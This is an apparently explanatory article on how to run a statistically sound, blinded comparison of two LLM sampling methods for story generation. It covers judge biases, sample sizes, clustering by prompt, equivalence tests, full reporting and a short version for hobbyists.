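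Judging each pair in both orders works better in combination with other changes. Zarei and colleagues reduced disagreement between the two orders by 44% to 65% by allowing the judge to call two summaries equal and asking it to consider several criteria before choosing. This doesn't show that the judge became more accurate, because a judge that called every pair equal would also give the same verdict in both orders. Soumik's results are more informative because they include human verdicts on 400 pairs. Swapping the order, scoring against a list of criteria and reasoning step by step raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with people from 58% to 69.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 63.5% to 71%. Some of this gain may come from the models calling more pairs ties, which counts as agreement when people also called them ties.

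Even the best of these judges disagreed with people on 29% of pairs. Swapping the order of the answers also doesn't correct a bias toward Markdown, because a biased judge will pick the formatted answer in both orders and appear consistent.

Blinding keeps judges from favouring a model because of its name, and these corrections can reduce some of the remaining biases. But no adjustment to the votes can show how many variants a company tried first, or whether it released the one that people judged. For that, readers need a record of every variant tested and a way to check that the released model is the one that was compared.

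## How to run a fair comparison of two samplers

A developer who compares two samplers can build that record from the start. Suppose the developer has written a new truncation sampler for a program that generates short stories. They have read a few dozen of its stories, knowing which sampler produced them, and prefer them to stories from plain temperature sampling. There is no agreed standard for testing such an impression. In 2026 NIST, the US standards agency, wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". But the statistics are old and well understood. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) applied them to language models, and several researchers have since tested or extended its advice.

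### The claim and the smallest difference that matters

The claim "The new sampler writes better stories" doesn't specify the model, the kind of stories or the alternative. The developer could be more specific: "With this model and the kinds of requests our users send, readers prefer the new sampler's stories to those from temperature sampling at its best temperature."

Before seeing any results, the developer also has to choose the smallest lead that would justify switching, because it determines how large the test must be and what will count as no real difference. Extra code and a new setting for users to learn might be worth it for a win rate of 55%, but not for 51%. Kaplan (2026) did this in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, which tested more efficient ways to run a model. He set the smallest difference of interest at 0.3 points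 on a seven-point scale, and wrote a prediction for every condition into the analysis program before generating any text.

The claim is about requests that users will send in future, and the test can include only a sample of them. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Estimates of the second are less certain, so the difference between two models can be statistically significant on the fixed set but not for the population. Since the developer wants to know about the population, the analysis has to account for chance in which prompts were included in the test.

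### Fixing everything except the sampler

Both samplers should use the same model file, engine version, prompts, and length limit. In the example, each prompt asks for a story of about 400 words, and the program stops at 800 tokens.

Engine defaults can spoil the baseline. The llama.cpp server has default settings for top-k (40), top-p (0.95) and min-p (0.05), so a developer who sets only the temperature may also get three truncation samplers. La Rosa avoided this by listing the samplers and their order in every request. He also found that the Llama prompt template inserts the current date, so the prompts would differ if a developer ran one sampler in May and the other in December. Alternating between the samplers prevents this and spreads any server problems evenly across them.

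La Rosa computed each seed from the model, sampler, temperature, question and repetition, and saved it with the output. This prevents anyone from trying several seeds and keeping the best. The texts still weren't exactly reproducible, because the server handled up to eight requests at once.

A bug in the new sampler's code could look like a difference in quality. Kaplan checked for such bugs with speculative decoding, in which a small model proposes tokens and the full model accepts or rejects them by a rule that provably leaves the full model's probabilities unchanged. Any difference in quality therefore had to come from the code or the measurement, and the check exposed two defects during development. In one result that Kaplan couldn't explain, a Llama model's score fell by 0.14 points (95% interval −0.27 to −0.01) with speculative decoding, and its answers to hard problems averaged 1,185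 tokens instead of 874. A developer can easily run the same check on a truncation sampler by using a setting that removes no tokens and confirming that the stories are as good as those from plain temperature sampling.

### Equal tuning on separate prompts

The developer sets aside 60 prompts for tuning and never uses them in the test. Each method gets 12 settings. Plain temperature sampling uses temperatures from 0.5 to 1.6 in steps of 0.1. The new sampler also has a threshold, so it uses three thresholds at each of four temperatures. Generating two stories per prompt at each setting produces 2,880 stories, which an LLM judge can score if the developer guards against its length and formatting biases.

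If the developer tuned for quality alone, the best-scoring setting might produce nearly the same story every time. The developer can prevent this by requiring a minimum diversity, such as that of plain sampling at temperature 1.0, and choosing each method's best-scoring setting from those that meet it.

Zhou, Keuper and Fritz (2024), in *Balancing Diversity and Risk in LLM Sampling*, warn that one sampler may beat another only because it happened to be tested at a better setting, since most papers test very few. They therefore compared samplers at equal risk. For each of 593 sentence openings from Wikipedia, they counted how many of a model's top-ranked tokens a sampler must keep to include every word that followed that opening in the data. If that number is 20, a sampler that keeps 30 tokens has a risk of 0.5, because it keeps 50% too many, and a sampler that keeps 10 has a recall of 0.5.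 For each sampler, they searched a grid of 2,000 settings, refining it where necessary, to find one with the target average risk, and then compared recall. The developer can't use this measure here, because plain temperature sampling keeps every token, but can still match the samplers on one quantity before comparing them on the other.

Miller advises against lowering both temperatures to make the results vary less, because this changes the behaviour under study and can even add noise. In his example, a model's chance of answering a true/false question correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions. At temperature zero, each chance becomes either 0 or 100%, which triples the variance between questions.

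### How many prompts and comparisons

For the test, the developer draws prompts at random from requests that users have actually sent, after removing near-duplicates and anything used in tuning. The number needed depends on the smallest win rate, p, that the test should detect. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a significant result if the true win rate is p, the number of independent comparisons is

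n = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p)))² / (p − 0.5)²

In the sample-size formula, 1.96 sets the 5% significance level and 0.84 sets the power at 80%. Detecting a win rate of 55% then takes 783 comparisons, while 60% takes 194 and 70% takes 47. Halving the win rate's margin over 50% roughly quadruples the number of comparisons needed.

Ten comparisons are almost useless by this standard. If the new sampler wins seven of them, the p-value is 0.34, above the 0.05 threshold. Only nine or ten wins would be significant, and a sampler with a true win rate of 70% would win that many 15% of the time.

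The formula assumes that every comparison is independent, which holds if each prompt supplies one pair of stories. But measuring diversity requires several stories from the same prompt, so suppose the developer generates four with each sampler and compares them in four pairs. If a prompt about a haunted lighthouse happens to suit the new sampler, it will tend to win all four, and the last three votes add less information than the first. With m comparisons per prompt, the developer has to multiply n by the design effect,

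1 + (m − 1)ρ

where ρ is the correlation between results on the same prompt. It is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always agree. With four comparisons and ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.9, so 783 comparisons become about 1,488, on 372 prompts.

| Comparisons per prompt | Design effect | Prompts | Total comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 783 | 783 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 509 | 1,018 |
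| 4 | 1.9 | 372 | 1,488 |
| 10 | 3.7 | 290 | 2,900 |

Using one comparison per prompt requires the least reading. Repeats are useful when prompts are scarce or when the developer needs them for diversity, but with ρ = 0.3, at least about 235 prompts are needed however many repeats are used.

ρ can be estimated from a pilot. With four independent comparisons per prompt and evenly matched samplers, the share won on each prompt would have a variance of 0.25/4, or 0.0625. If the variance in the pilot is 0.119, or 1.9 times as large, ρ is about 0.3. The value of ρ varies widely in practice. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) repeated each of 36 programming tasks 13 times, and its design effects ranged from 2.4 to 12.4, which implies correlations from about 0.1 to 0.95.

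Prompts can also be related to one another, which can make a score less precise. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) studied mathematics problems generated from templates by changing details such as names and numbers. With 100 problems from 100 templates, a model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points between random draws. With ten problems from each of ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points, and 95% intervals that ignored the templates contained the right score only 51% of the time. The correlation between problems from the same template was about 0.74. It was only about 0.03 between programming tasks from the same code repository, so the effect of grouping depends heavily on the material. A set of 372 story prompts made by changing the hero's name in 30 outlines would be much closer to 30 independent prompts than to 372.

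Qiu also tested whether a pilot can predict how much the standard deviation will grow. Pilots with 15 of the original questions were almost exactly right in the typical case, but individual pilots were off by as much as 16%. The developer should therefore plan for a somewhat higher ρ than the pilot estimate.

### Keeping every output and hiding the labels

The test produces 2,976 stories, and the developer keeps all of them, including empty ones and ones that hit the length limit. La Rosa's server sometimes returned garbled text with a token count of zero, or an error message with no text, and he recorded these cases as failures. At temperature 1.3 they made up 44% of the over-length answers from one Llama model on the multiple-choice test, so deleting them as technical glitches would have made high temperatures look much safer. Saved data also lets other people find mistakes. Without the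 raw scores that min-p's developers had posted, Schaeffer and colleagues could not have discovered that a third of the method's human ratings were missing from the paper.

For each comparison, a program shows the two stories in random order without naming the samplers, and records which sampler produced which story in a file that nobody opens until voting ends. The labels should be new each time, so that a rater can't form an opinion of "Model A". Votes by the same rater may also resemble one another, but if each rater judges only 20 pairs, the test needs about 75 raters and no single person's taste can decide the result.

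Readers should compare the two samplers' outputs directly. Min-p's developers instead had a judge compare each sampler with a common baseline. If the samplers are close in quality, this indirect method takes about four times as many comparisons to estimate the gap between them with the same precision, because each sampler's win rate has its own error and is estimated from half the comparisons.

A few disguised comparisons can check the procedure. In 100 of them, both stories come from plain temperature sampling, and the program labels one "new" at random. The story labeled "new" should win between 40 and 60 times, and a result far outside this range would suggest a fault in the program. In another 20, one story is nonsense because it was sampled at a very high temperature. Raters who often choose the nonsense aren't reading the stories, which may have happened in the first min-p study.

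### Measuring quality and diversity

A vote between two stories, one from each sampler, measures the samplers' relative quality. Scores on a scale are also useful, but they have a ceiling. Kaplan's judge gave the top rating to 68% of the unmodified Qwen model's answers, so on those prompts a change could lower the rating but not raise it. A vote avoids this problem because a reader can still prefer one of two stories that both deserve top marks.

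Rating new text helps more than rating the same text again. When Kaplan's LLM judge rated the same answer twice, its ratings had a standard deviation of 0.26 points. When the model answered the same prompt twice, the difference between the two ratings had a standard deviation of 0.94. The judge's inconsistency accounted for only 8% of the variance in a comparison, so a better judge would hardly have narrowed the intervals. Human readers disagree more, as the XTC study showed, so a second reader per pair may be worth paying for.

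To measure diversity, the developer takes the four stories that each sampler wrote for a prompt and averages the difference between them over all six pairs, for example using the embedding distance from the XTC study. Both samplers need the same number of stories, of similar length, because many measures of variety change with length. Automatic creativity scores have a similar problem. In the bottle experiment by Haase and colleagues, longer ideas tended to get higher originality scores (a correlation of 0.35). They also counted exact repetitions across outputs, which is easy to compute and interpret. GPT-5.1's ideas were 99.5% unique, while Gemma 3 27B repeated specific phrases in 64% of its outputs. The same count could show how often a sampler names the hero of its stories Elara.

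### Analysing the results by prompt

Suppose the new sampler wins 833 of the 1,488 comparisons, or 56%. If the developer treats the votes as independent, the 95% interval runs from 53.5% to 58.5%, which is too narrow. The developer can correct this by resampling whole prompts, as La Rosa did with questions, keeping each prompt's four results together. With ρ = 0.3, the interval then runs from about 52.5% to 59.5%. Both intervals exclude 50%, but at a win rate of 53% only the narrower one would, and a developer who relied on it would announce an improvement that the data don't support. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), which also resamples whole questions, cites a finding that standard errors in typical evaluations are 40% to 60% too small, which would make the true ones 1.7 to 2.5 times as large.

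Resampling needs a reasonable number of prompts. In Qiu's tests, intervals meant to contain the right score 95% of the time did so 85% of the time when the problems came from ten templates, and 53% when they came from two code repositories. With a single repository, the intervals never contained the right score, because there was nothing to resample.

If raters also score each story, the developer should subtract one sampler's score from the other's on each prompt and analyse the differences. Some prompts lead to good stories with any sampler, and subtraction removes that shared effect. The variance of the difference is

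Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

If both sets of scores have the same variance and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the estimated difference, so half as many prompts give the same precision. Miller's worked example has these properties but mistakenly puts the reduction at a third. The same error affects his often useful rule that a test needs about 1,000 questions to detect a three-point difference. He calculated 969, but the correct figure is about 727. For HumanEval's 164 programming tasks, Wang estimates that pairing alone reduces the smallest significant difference from 11 points to 8.

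NIST recommends another option, a mixed model, which estimates the effects of questions and of repeated answers together. It often gives narrower intervals, but only if its extra assumptions hold. For a first test, resampling is easier to explain and to do correctly.

The rule for counting ties should be set before the test. If the new sampler wins 45% of comparisons, loses 35% and ties 20%, its win rate is 55% with ties counted as half a win and 56.25% with ties left out. Both rules are fair and give nearly the same p-value, but a 55% win rate means something different under each, so the number of comparisons needed to detect it differs too. With 20% ties, the developer needs about 626 independent comparisons under the first rule and 979 under the second.

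### When the difference isn't significant

A result that isn't significant may mean that the samplers are equally good or that the test was too small to detect a difference. Seven wins out of ten, for example, isn't significant and is compatible with true win rates from about 40% to 89%. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback* reports that a change of wording raised one model's score by 27.6 points. The test could reliably detect only effects of 34.9 points or more, so a 27.6-point effect "can neither be shown nor ruled out".

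To show that two samplers are practically equal, the developer needs an equivalence test. Since a lead of less than five points doesn't matter in the example, the samplers count as equivalent if the 90% interval for the win rate lies entirely between 45% and 55%. (The interval is 90% because the procedure combines two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one against each limit.) With 372 prompts, four possible results would lead to four conclusions:

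| Win rate | 95% interval | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 47.5% to 54.5% | 48.1% to 53.9% | Practically equal |
| 53% | 49.5% to 56.5% | 50.1% to 55.9% | Undecided |
| 56% | 52.5% to 59.5% | 53.1% to 58.9% | Better, but perhaps by too little to matter |
| 62% | 58.6% to 65.4% | 59.1% to 64.9% | Better by enough to matter |

If the samplers really are equal, this test has a 75% chance of showing it. Raising that to 80% would take 407 prompts.

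In Kaplan's results on hard problems, two samples from the same unmodified model differed by 0.33 points, with an interval from −0.72 to 0.07. The difference wasn't significant, but the 40 problems were also too few to show equivalence within 0.3 points, even though the true difference was zero by design. Kaplan slightly overstates his results when he describes a model compressed to 4 bits as indistinguishable from the original at 0.3 points in every domain tested. Its interval for Chinese prose ran from −0.42 to 0.10, which fails his criterion.

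### Reporting every condition

The report should give all 24 tuning settings with their scores, the two the developer chose, and the quality and diversity results with uncertainty intervals. It should also include the disguised checks, the number of ties and failed outputs, and any raters the developer excluded and why. The developer should publish the stories, votes, seeds and code if users' privacy allows.

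The developer named one main comparison in advance, so its p-value needs no correction. If the developer then tests horror, romance and comedy separately, or adds three more samplers, the extra tests need one. *evalci* (2026) describes a free Python library that applies the correction to every comparison in the data, including those the user might not have planned to report. The library also calculates clustered standard errors and sample sizes.

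### A version for one person with an afternoon

A hobbyist who wants to choose a sampler for personal use can keep the most important safeguards and drop the rest:

1. Collect 58 story requests of the kind you normally write, and ask for about 250 words each time.
2. Use eight of them for tuning. Try three settings of each sampler, read the 48 stories without labels, and choose one setting for each sampler.
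3. Generate one story with each sampler for the other 50 requests, and keep whatever comes out.
4. Have a short program shuffle the order of the requests and of the two stories, and save the key in a separate file.
5. Pick the better story in every pair, with no ties, and open the key only at the end.

At a minute per story, tuning takes about 50 minutes, and the 50 comparisons take about an hour and 40 minutes. Each prompt is used for only one comparison, so the results don't need to be clustered by prompt. The new sampler has to win at least 33 of the 50 comparisons for a significant result (p = 0.03). The table shows how likely it is to win that many.

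| True win rate | Chance of a significant result |
|---|---|
| 55% | 8% |
| 60% | 24% |
| 70% | 78% |
| 80% | 99% |

This version can detect a difference that a reader would notice in most pairs, but it will usually miss differences as small as most of those between well-tuned samplers in the earlier cases. A significant result will also tend to overstate the difference. Passing requires at least 33 wins, or 66%, so a sampler with a true win rate of 55% can pass only if its measured lead over 50% is at least three times its real lead.

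With samples this small, the usual formula for a confidence interval, which is based on the normal distribution, is unreliable. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small evaluations and found that its intervals were too narrow. Even with 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. If a model gets all ten questions right, the formula gives an interval from 100% to 100%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which takes one line of code and gives 72% to 100% in that case. For 33 wins out of 50, it gives 52% to 78%.

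They also suggest a Bayesian method that estimates the probability that one model is better. For seven wins out of ten it gives 89%, which sounds far more convincing than a p-value of 0.34. But the method starts by assuming that every win rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely. For two samplers, that gives far too much weight to extreme win rates, because most measured win rates at sensible settings have been fairly close to 50%.

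The afternoon test measures one person's taste, which is all a hobbyist needs. It doesn't measure diversity, because it has only one story per sampler for each prompt. It can also miss rare failures. If none of the new sampler's 50 stories turns into nonsense, its true rate of nonsense could still be nearly 6%.

### Whether small changes are worth testing

The full test requires about 100 hours of reading, at four minutes per pair. A developer who changes a default from 0.9 to 0.95 could reasonably object that such a change would never justify that much reading, and that improvements would stop if each one needed 372 prompts.

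The objection is right about many decisions. If a change is free and easy to reverse, and the alternative has no better evidence behind it, the developer can choose either one. But the evidence has to match what the developer says about the choice. The developer can state a personal preference for the new default without a test, but needs one to claim that readers prefer it.

Detecting the effect of a small change takes a large test. A win rate of 51% takes about 19,600 independent comparisons to detect, so someone who tries ten such changes on 50 prompts each will learn almost nothing about any of them. It makes more sense to test the ten changes as one package, or to leave them untested and spend the effort on a change that might have a large effect.

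Developers can also reduce the cost of a test. An LLM can judge all 1,488 pairs cheaply, while people judge a few hundred of them to check that its judgments agree with readers'. For failures such as nonsense or endless text, developers can count the outputs that hit the length limit, which requires no judge. A developer who has run one full test already has the prompts, the program and an estimate of ρ for the next. However, the prompts become a less reliable test if the developer keeps adjusting samplers to do well on them.

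Testing in stages saves the most work. The developer runs the afternoon version first and continues to the larger test only if the result looks promising. The larger test uses new prompts, and its analysis leaves out the first 50. Adding prompts until the result becomes significant instead makes false positives more likely. If two samplers are equally good, checking at five evenly spaced points and stopping at the first p-value below 0.05 raises the chance of a false positive from 5% to about 14%.
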